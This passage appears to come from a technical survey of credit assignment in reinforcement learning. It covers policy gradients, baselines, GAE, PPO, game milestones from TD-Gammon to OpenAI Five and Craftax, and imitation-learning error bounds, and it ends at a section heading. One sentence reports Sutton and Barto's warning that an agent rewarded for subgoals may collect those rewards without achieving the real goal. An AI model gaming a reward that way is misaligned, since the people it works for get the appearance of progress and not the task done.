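The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s. Here Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The formula contains no gradient of d(s).

The proof begins with the value of a state, which is the sum of π(a|s) × Q(s, a) over the actions. Changing θ alters this value through both π and Q. Q consists of a reward, which θ does not affect, and the average discounted value of the next states. The gradient of Q is therefore the average gradient of those discounted values, and the same argument applies to each of them. Repeating the argument to the end of the episode leaves one term for each state, weighted by how often the agent reaches it. In the two-step task, the value of PREPARE already includes the benefit of reaching READY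 more often.

If the agent picks at random, PREPARE is worth 2.25 and QUICK is worth 1. The theorem then gives a gradient of 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.25 − 1) = 0.3125 for the PREPARE preference. With a step size of 0.1, the preference should rise by about 0.031 per attempt on average.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that a version of the method converges to a locally optimal policy for a broad class of approximations that includes neural networks. No small change would improve such a policy, but it may still be poor. The proof requires the estimated action values to have a form that matches the policy. Methods that choose the highest-valued action lacked a similar guarantee of convergence, partly because a tiny change in one estimate can make the agent switch actions.

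### Why long tasks make the estimate noisy

REINFORCE's estimate of the policy gradient is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had received little attention. Part of the difficulty is that the return after an action also depends on everything that happens later.

Suppose an early action raises the return by 1, and each of the next 100 steps adds or subtracts 1 at random. These random rewards give the return a standard deviation of 10, ten times the effect of the action. The agent needs to try the action and its alternative about 800 times each before the difference between their average returns is twice its standard error. If 10,000 random steps follow, it needs about 80,000 tries of each. When the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, the noise does not grow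 with the length of the task, but each action usually has a smaller effect on the result.

One remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, which can be any number that doesn't depend on the action taken. This leaves the average update unchanged because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. A natural choice of baseline is the estimated value of the state. The return minus this baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average in that state.

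The next table shows how much each possible attempt changes the PREPARE preference when the agent chooses at random in both states and the step size is 0.1. The value of START is 1.625.

| Attempt | Probability | Return | No baseline | Baseline of 1.625 | Accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 1/2 | 1 | −0.050 | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| PREPARE, FINISH | 1/4 | 4.5 | +0.225 | +0.144 | +0.031 |
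| PREPARE, STOP | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 | +0.031 |
| Average | | | +0.031 | +0.031 | +0.031 |

The baseline cuts the variance of the update by about half. It also makes QUICK less likely after the agent tries it, because a return of 1 is below average. In the corridor task, Sutton and Barto found that REINFORCE learned much faster with a learned baseline and could use a policy step size sixteen times as large as the best one without it. GRPO, a later method for language models, uses the average score of a group of attempts as its baseline.

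An actor-critic method replaces the rest of the return with a forecast. This can remove most of the luck that comes after an action, which a baseline cannot remove. With accurate forecasts, the TD error for PREPARE is +0.625, as in the earlier example, whether the agent then chooses FINISH or STOP. This update therefore has no noise, as the last column of the table shows.

### The price of relying on a critic

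That result depends on an accurate critic. If the critic has been trained mostly on QUICK, it might value START at 0.5 and READY at 0. When the agent chooses PREPARE, the TD error is then 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the agent becomes less likely to prepare. When it chooses QUICK, the error is +0.5. Every update at START therefore favors the wrong action until the critic learns READY's value. Statisticians use the term bias for error that remains no matter how many samples are averaged. Sutton and Barto note that a baseline alone adds no bias. Bias enters when the learner uses forecasts in place of rewards it has yet to receive.

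In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues published generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which lets an engineer choose how far to trust the critic. It adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards, written δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on, and gives the later ones less weight:

advantage = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

The number λ, from 0 to 1, plays the same role as in eligibility traces. The estimate uses only the first TD error when λ = 0, and equals the full return minus the baseline when λ = 1, because the intermediate forecasts cancel. With the bad critic above, PREPARE followed by FINISH produces TD errors of −0.5 and 5, so the estimated advantage is −0.5 + 4.5λ. This is −0.5 at λ = 0, which has the wrong sign, 1.75 at λ = 0.5, and 4 at λ = 1.

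Raising λ makes the advantage estimate less sensitive to the critic's errors but noisier. Sutton and Barto show the same tradeoff for eligibility traces, with intermediate values of λ generally working best across four test problems, including pole-balancing. With the common choices γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the TD errors add up to about 17. A reward that comes more than a few dozen steps after an action has almost no direct effect on that action's estimated advantage. It affects the estimate mainly through the critic's forecasts, which the critic has to learn first.

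Even a good estimate can mislead when it comes from a small batch of attempts. If the agent makes a large change in the wrong direction, its worse policy then collects worse data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each action in the batch, PPO calculates the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the agent took it. It then maximises the average of

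the smaller of [ratio × advantage] and [clipped ratio × advantage]

where clipping confines the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the agent gains nothing by pushing the ratio above 1.2. In the worked example, the probability of PREPARE rose from 0.50 to 0.61, a ratio of 1.22. With PPO, the incentive to raise it further would disappear at 0.60. The limit isn't strict, because an update can overshoot it.

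The clip lets an engineer make several passes over the same batch, so the agent needs less practice. It also limits the damage from noise, but it doesn't make the advantage estimates more accurate. PPO also introduces some bias, because after the first update the data come from an earlier policy and the clipped actions drop out of the calculation. The update therefore no longer exactly follows the gradient of the average return.

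### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

The discount factor γ determines how much a distant reward can matter, even with perfect estimates. Researchers often treat 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights on all future rewards, as the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, but their weight continues to shrink. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the hundredth step keeps about 37% of its weight, and one at the five-hundredth keeps less than 1%.

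Suppose the designer of the two-step task adds a wait between PREPARE and the reward of 5. PREPARE remains better than QUICK for delays of up to 15 steps with γ = 0.9, and up to 160 steps with γ = 0.99. Beyond those limits, an agent that learned perfectly would choose QUICK, because QUICK is better under its objective.

A high γ brings back some of the noise. In the earlier example, where each later step adds or subtracts 1, the random part of the return has a standard deviation of at most 2.3 with γ = 0.9 and at most 7.1 with γ = 0.99, however long the task lasts. An engineer may therefore choose a lower γ than the task calls for, which makes learning more reliable but teaches the agent to pursue nearer results.

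### Three causes of failure

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define credit assignment as learning how an action influences an outcome from finite experience. They say the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly understood and most systems use action values as a stand-in. The three difficulties they name are delayed effects, transpositions and a lack of action influence.

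Delay slows one-step methods, adds noise to full returns and shrinks rewards through discounting.

"Transposition" is a chess term for reaching the same position by a different order of moves. Suppose START had three actions that all led to READY. A success would follow whichever one the agent chose, so that action would deserve no more credit than the other two. REINFORCE without a baseline would still make that action more likely. A learner that doesn't recognise READY as the same state on each route must also learn the value of FINISH three times.

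Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the third difficulty with a small environment in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. After a success, plain REINFORCE also reinforces the later choices. These updates cancel out over many episodes, but until then they are noise. The exact advantage of every later choice would be 0, since neither action is better than average. However, the agent needs experience to learn the advantages accurately enough. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that in more complex environments an agent's actions affect a vanishingly small part of the outcome, which makes their influence harder to separate from luck.

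### An action never tried earns no credit

Q-learning and REINFORCE learn only from actions that appear in their data, so an agent that settles on QUICK too early never discovers READY. Williams calls search a necessary component of any RL algorithm.

Q-learning agents often explore by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time. They can also explore by starting with estimates that are too high. If every value starts at 10 and α = 0.5, trying QUICK once lowers its value to 5.5, so even an agent that always chooses the action with the highest value tries PREPARE next. Williams notes that this works when the estimates are always optimistic and become more realistic with experience.

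REINFORCE explores because its policy is random, but it can explore much less as it learns. If the preference for QUICK becomes 5 higher than the preference for PREPARE, the agent prepares only once in about 150 attempts. REINFORCE can also learn to avoid a good plan because the agent still carries it out badly. While the agent rarely picks FINISH, the policy gradient lowers the probability of PREPARE, so the agent visits READY less often and has fewer chances to learn about FINISH. Q-learning avoids this problem as long as the agent keeps trying every action.

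Neither method helps much before the agent first succeeds. If a task gives a reward only after twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, every return is 0, so plain REINFORCE changes nothing and Q-values that start at 0 stay at 0.

Minsky proposed rewarding subgoals, but Sutton and Barto warn that an agent may collect those rewards without achieving the real goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge of how to do a task into the agent's initial policy or initial values instead.

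## 1992 to 2026: games that tested learning from the final result

Convergence proofs don't show whether a program can learn a difficult skill from delayed rewards in a practical amount of time, so researchers used games to test this. In backgammon and Go, they could also directly compare programs trained to copy human experts with programs trained to win.

### Backgammon: Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

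In the early 1990s, few researchers had reason to expect much of RL. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, writes that RL had had few practical successes on large problems and that credit assignment over long delays had remained extremely difficult. Barto recalls that RL also had a reputation for being very slow, which he thinks was fair when it was compared with supervised learning.

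Gerald Tesauro had already built a backgammon program, Neurogammon, by using supervised learning to train a neural network on recorded expert games. The network's inputs were the number of pieces on each point of the board and hand-designed features that expressed concepts experts use. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad and played at a strong intermediate level.

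TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. After each roll of the dice, the program used its network to estimate the outcome of every position it could move to, usually about 20, and chose the move with the best estimate. The only reward came at the end of the game and was not discounted. After each move, TD learning with eligibility traces shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its newest one. The network's weights were random at first, so early games could last for hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a game between people.

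The first version received only the raw board position. After 200,000 games by Tesauro's account, or 300,000 by Sutton and Barto's, it played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from experts and used their concepts. Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the same hand-designed features, and it clearly surpassed Neurogammon. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because self-play also supplied as many games as Tesauro's computers could run. Sutton and Barto list the results of later versions against leading human players:

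| Version | Games of self-play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Won by 6 points over 20 games |

Learning doesn't account for all of this improvement, since from version 2.0 onwards the program also considered its opponent's possible replies.

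TD-Gammon changed how people play some opening rolls in backgammon. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always moved a piece to a point where the opponent could easily hit it, hoping to build a strong position there. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to advancing one of its two rearmost pieces. When it played out both moves thousands of times with random dice, the second did better. A few top players tried that move in tournaments, and nearly everyone soon adopted it. A program trained to predict expert moves would have learned the older move, and its designer would have counted the better one as an error.

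The program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between many good and bad moves. Tesauro explains that the program could still choose well because the positions it compared were very similar, so its errors were similar too and mostly cancelled out.

Backgammon also suits this kind of learning. The dice produced varied positions even though TD-Gammon always played the move it rated highest. They also help bring every game to an end, even between players who move at random, so the program always receives a reward. Tesauro expected that learning by self-play in chess or Go, which have no dice, would need some other source of randomness. It is therefore hard to tell how much of TD-Gammon's success came from TD learning and how much from the choice of game.

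### AlphaGo: the same network before and after RL

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices for each move. Many people thought a program that could beat a professional was at least a decade away. The best earlier program based only on supervised learning won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best previous network. They then trained a copy with a policy-gradient method by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. As in REINFORCE, the update for every move in a game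 used the final result.

The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It had the same structure and started with the original's weights, so the gain came from the RL training. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did not look ahead.

The complete AlphaGo program looked ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game but focuses on the promising ones. One network suggested which moves to explore. The network trained to copy people worked better in this role than the one trained by RL, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best move.

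A separate value network was trained by supervised learning to estimate who would win from each position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then took the training data from games that the RL network had played against itself, using 30 million positions, each from a different game. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

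AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero: better predictions, worse play

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human moves, so its success did not show whether RL alone could reach that level. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started with random weights and was given only the rules. A single network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

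Before each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by this network. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, the program trained the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the actual winner. The improved network then guided a better search in the next games. Most of this training is formally supervised learning, but the program generated its own targets, which improved as it learned to win.

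AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and came to prefer some previously unknown ones. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human games and used it in a similar player. This network predicted 60.4% of human moves in a test set, the best result at the time. It predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did. Yet AlphaGo Zero defeated the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting training.

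Higher accuracy did not always mean stronger play, because a measure of accuracy counts every move that differs from the expert's as the same error, whether it is a disaster, an equally good alternative or an improvement. Suppose two players face 100 positions from a professional's games. The first chooses the professional's move in 60 of them, but two of its other moves are blunders that would lose the game. The second matches the professional in only 50, but all its other moves are at least as good as the professional's. The second is the better Go player despite its lower accuracy.

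The result on predicting winners has a similar explanation, because the value of a position depends on how the players will continue. A professional may often lose from a position that AlphaGo Zero would win against itself, so a network trained on AlphaGo Zero's games can predict the results of those games accurately and still be inaccurate for professional games.

Predicting experts' moves is still useful. In the 2016 work, small gains in prediction accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. A learner that often makes poor moves improves by copying better players, but once it approaches their level, matching them more closely may not improve its play.

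AlphaGo Zero tested search as well as RL. In a longer run with a larger network, the complete program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network without search was rated 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. The search needed the exact rules of the game to work out what each move would lead to. A later program, MuZero, removed this requirement by learning a model.

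### Montezuma's Revenge: when reward hardly ever comes

Every finished game of Go has a winner, so even a beginner playing itself receives useful rewards, but many video games give an unskilled player no rewards at all. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on 49 Atari games. DQN learned from the screen and the score, and in 29 games it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the tester scored 4,367.

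To earn the first points in that game, a player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A wrong move can be fatal. DQN explored by occasionally pressing buttons at random, which almost never produces the whole sequence, so it had no reward to learn from. Its discount factor of 0.99 would also have hindered long plans, because at 15 decisions a second it gives an effective horizon of only about seven seconds.

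Later programs improved mainly by exploring differently. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave an agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. One network learned to predict the output of another network whose weights were random and fixed. It predicted poorly on screens unlike those it had trained on, so its error could serve as a measure of novelty. The agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than a typical human player.

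Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed at Uber, averaged over 43,000. It kept a record of the situations it had reached, restored the game to a promising one and explored from there. It then trained a policy to follow the best routes reliably. Both methods still used the game's score, but they could explore without first scoring points. Go-Explore's first stage required returning the game to a saved state, which is seldom possible outside a simulation.

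### OpenAI Five: a 45-minute game

In the video game *Dota 2*, two teams of five players each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that RL researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long tasks to require fundamentally new methods.

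Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead used PPO and generalized advantage estimation at very large scale. The program played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though this figure counts a game as a win if the human players abandoned it.

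The program learned from winning and losing, but the team also rewarded it for events such as collecting resources and gave it a signal when characters died. They chose these rewards at the start, using their knowledge of the game, and report that the additional signals were important for successful training. Hand-written rules also decided which items the characters bought, and the games used only 17 of the 117 available characters.

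The discount settings help explain why intermediate rewards mattered. Berner and colleagues trained the program with an effective horizon of 180 seconds of game time, then resumed training with longer horizons. With the 180-second horizon, a win 45 minutes away keeps less than a millionth of its weight. Even with a horizon of 12 minutes, the longest they tried, it keeps only about 2%. A reward for gathering resources arrives much sooner, so it can reinforce a useful early choice long before the game is decided.

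Increasing the horizon raised the program's win rate, although the gains shrank at the longest settings. Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes, or thousands of steps. The experiment shows that giving more weight to later rewards improved play, but it is weaker evidence that the program could trace a particular result to a choice made ten minutes earlier, because the critic's forecasts and the intermediate rewards could divide that delay into shorter parts. The team started these tests with a skilled program because they did not expect an untrained one to plan so far ahead.

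The program's style of play became more patient. Early in training, it favoured large fights over gathering resources for later, and it often lost long games when opponents avoided those fights. It later learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind.

This took 180 days of training spread over ten months. At its peak, the system used 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network, and it processed about two million time steps every two seconds. At that rate, the training would amount to tens of thousands of years of play. In early tests, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and data only a few minutes out of date also slowed it considerably. Changes to the game and the program took up some of the ten months. A new version trained from scratch with the final set-up needed only two months and about a fifth of the computing power,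 and it won over 98% of its games against the original.

### What games supply

A game's rules define success exactly, and a computer can usually check it with very little computation. Much human work has no such exact definition of success. People may still dispute the quality of a medical treatment plan or a new law years later, and many other causes will have affected the result.

Games are also easy to repeat many times. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes 12 simulated environments that each run at a million steps per second. By contrast, Tesauro noted in 1995 that a program learning to trade on financial markets might have only a fixed amount of historical data. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the program keeps getting games at about the right level of difficulty.

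Finally, a game can be restarted after a loss. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without harming anyone or anything, while a company that makes a bad investment cannot go back and choose another. Berner and colleagues accordingly limit their hypothesis about where their methods would work to two-team contests that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel.

### Craftax: 20 billion steps from scratch

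Craftax is a survival game designed to test RL. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through a dungeon. An episode can last 100,000 steps. Each of the 67 achievements gives a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. The last achievement is to defeat a boss on the eighth level.

Players repeatedly face the choice in the two-step task. For example, a player who stops to gather materials for armour is more exposed to monsters at that moment, but safer in the dungeon later. The reward for survival may come thousands of steps after the decision to gather them.

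Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, reports a policy that earned 71% of the maximum return. It learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and fought its way down to the sixth level. It started with no knowledge of the game and learned through PPO, using a network with 14 million parameters and a memory of earlier observations. Training took 20 billion steps, which would take a person more than 600 years at one step per second.

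The achievements made exploration much easier than it is in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once and entered the dungeon in about four episodes. PPO could reinforce early successes, and the resulting skills made harder achievements possible.

Fast simulation makes so much practice feasible. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) ran PPO for a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, using Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game. PPO averaged 90% of the best possible reward. At the same speed, 20 billion steps would take less than a day, though the full game is more demanding.

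Other methods need much less practice. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports an agent that used a learned model of Craftax-Classic and earned 67.4% of the maximum reward after only a million steps, slightly above the human level of 65.0%. Prior knowledge can reduce the practice needed even further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose language-model agents the goal of defeating the final dragon in *Minecraft*, a larger survival game. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, died 605 times and succeeded in just over 27 hours. They could draw on what the underlying model had already learned, while the Craftax policy had to learn even how to use a pickaxe by trial and error.

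## 2010 to 2026: how copying and online learning fare over long tasks

AlphaGo Zero's victory over a player trained on human games showed that learning to win can beat copying, but it didn't show how copying fares as tasks get longer. Theorists have studied this since 2010 by calculating how the loss in performance from a copier's mistakes grows with the number of steps. Others have examined online learning, whose usual measure of success doesn't count an action's effects on later rounds.

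### How one mistake leads to others

An agent that learns by copying can end up in situations that its training didn't cover, like the car that drifts to the edge of the road. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the agent's mistakes can therefore compound, and its total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has H steps and each step can cost at most 1. In situations from the expert's records, the copier chooses the wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it never recovers. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the calculation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the copier then loses that step and all later ones, H − t +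 1 in total. The expected cost is

Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

There are H terms and none is larger than εH, so the sum is at most εH². It also can't exceed H, the total if the agent fails at every step.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the copier has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and the expected cost is about 37. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 1.

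| Steps | Each mistake costs one step | No recovery after the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |

Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the figure in the last column. The figure grows more slowly in longer tasks because the copier is already failing at a large share of the steps.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's situations

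Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) saw this problem in two video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In *Super Tux Kart*, a program learned to copy a person's steering on a track that floats in space. The program kept falling off, and more laps from the person didn't help, because the laps were very similar and the program couldn't learn from them how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program that learned to copy it sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and often got stuck there.

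Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a policy to copy it.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 new examples each. With an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

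Ross and colleagues used online learning to explain why this works. They treated each pass through the loop as one round, with the loss being how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the situations the policy itself reaches. Retraining on all the data selects the policy that would have done best over the rounds so far, which is a standard online learning method. If the method's regret is low, the average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the trained policies must then copy the expert about that well in the situations it reaches itself.

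For such a policy, the extra cost is at most about uεH, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 3 if a mistake adds at most 3 to the total cost. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as 100, and the bound returns to 100.

DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes are easy to correct. It also needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and the number of training rounds it needs grows with uH. Some policy of the chosen type must also copy the expert well in all the situations that successive policies reach, including unusual ones caused by early mistakes. The ε in DAgger's bound is the error rate across those situations, which may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own records.

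Rajaraman and colleagues proved that without such assumptions, asking the expert doesn't improve the worst case. For any learner, there is a task with S states where the expected shortfall after N attempts is on the order of SH²/N. If the learner later enters a state that it never encountered in training, it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. They reduced the shortfall's growth from H² to H^1.5 for learners that are told how the environment responds to actions, when the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

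DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike, whether they are harmless or send the kart off the track. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, therefore developed a version that uses information about how bad the consequences of each action are. This information matters especially when a robot can't copy every action because its sensors or body differ from its human teacher's. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that such a learner has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are particularly harmful.

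### When copying need not get worse with length

For over a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can do much better than the bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss, including when engineers fine-tune them on recordings of long tasks.

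For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's return − copier's return ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of complete recordings. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. With a million possible policies, 1,400 recordings guarantee with 95% confidence that the shortfall is at most about a tenth of R, whether an attempt lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

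The proof uses the chance that the copier departs from the expert at any point in an attempt. Until the first departure, both go through the same situations, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the copier is in control. The copier loses at most R when it departs. Minimising the logarithmic loss over whole recordings makes departures rarer as the number of recordings grows, however long the recordings are.

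This is consistent with the earlier calculation, which kept the error rate at 1% per step while the task grew longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of recordings fixed, and a longer recording contains more examples to learn from.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use largely the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, the cost can again grow with H².
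- The total reward must stay within a fixed limit. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert sometimes chooses at random and every step can earn a reward, the learner may need a number of recordings that grows with H².

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can do better for every type of policy. (They call methods such as DAgger "online" because the learner collects data as it trains.) Interaction can still help in some cases. For example, when the expert's first action is very hard to copy but any error is easy to correct on the next step, DAgger can learn the correction and ignore the first action.

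The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the copier's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. It grew in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex policy. However, the experts were neural networks, and each copier had the same design as its expert. This guaranteed that the copier could represent the expert's policy, which isn't guaranteed when a program copies a person.

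Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied copying when the learner can't match the expert exactly. A small language model may be unable to reproduce the behavior of a large one, and a robot that sees only the current camera image can't match a person who remembers earlier ones. In such cases, minimizing the logarithmic loss can produce a policy whose error grows with the number of steps, even though the learner could represent a much better one. They proved that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including interactive methods. The recordings contain enough information to avoid the problem, but the method that avoids it is too slow for practical use.

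### Exponential errors with continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on matching the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when the actions are chess moves or words. But a robot chooses continuous quantities, such as forces and joint angles. If the expert applies a force of 2.37 newtons, a copier can come very close but will almost never match it exactly, so by an exact-match measure it is wrong at nearly every step.

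Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that small errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem easy to control, where the effect of any disturbance fades quickly both when the expert is in control and when nobody acts. They constructed tasks of this kind in which, over H steps, the copier's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's own data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

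In this construction, the environment follows one of two sets of physical laws, and the records don't show which. The expert's policy for each set stabilises that system but destabilises the other. A copier that closely matches the expert's actions therefore destabilises at least one of the two possible systems, and its small errors build up. It could avoid this by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the expert. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

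The theorem applies to any method that learns only from the expert's records, even if it is also given the reward, so it covers reinforcement learning from stored data. Those records don't show how the system responds to actions the expert didn't take, which practice in the environment could reveal.

The theorem covers only fairly simple copiers, whose actions change smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can avoid the problem in their examples, and that ordinary copying works if the expert's records cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system can be unstable, no method that learns only from records can rule out exponential growth in errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies,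 predicting several actions at once and recording a greater variety of situations.

Almost all leading robot policies now use action chunking, in which the robot observes its surroundings once and then carries out several predicted actions. Its advantage does not seem to depend on shortening the task by reducing the number of decisions. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. A policy that chose every action separately, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as action chunking or better.

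Part of the reason is that people react with a delay. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what had been visible ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues also found that relying on older observations reduces the build-up of errors, and that a policy trained on chunks behaves like a group of policies with different delays, which makes it more robust. Chunking's success in practice therefore does not simply confirm that shorter tasks are easier to copy.

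### Guarantees that stop at the expert's level

All these bounds limit how far the copier falls below the expert. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad. In the two-step task, a perfect copy of an expert who always chooses QUICK has no shortfall, although PREPARE would be better. DAgger doesn't fix this, because it labels START with the expert's choice, which is QUICK.

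A copier may still do better than its expert, but these theorems don't guarantee it. The learner could reliably improve on the expert if the expert also gave the expected return of each action. If the expert would choose FINISH at READY, then at START it would report 4.5 for PREPARE and 1 for QUICK, and the learner could see that the expert's own choice, QUICK, was worse. But these expected returns are action values, which an RL agent tries to estimate from rewards.

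### What standard regret leaves out

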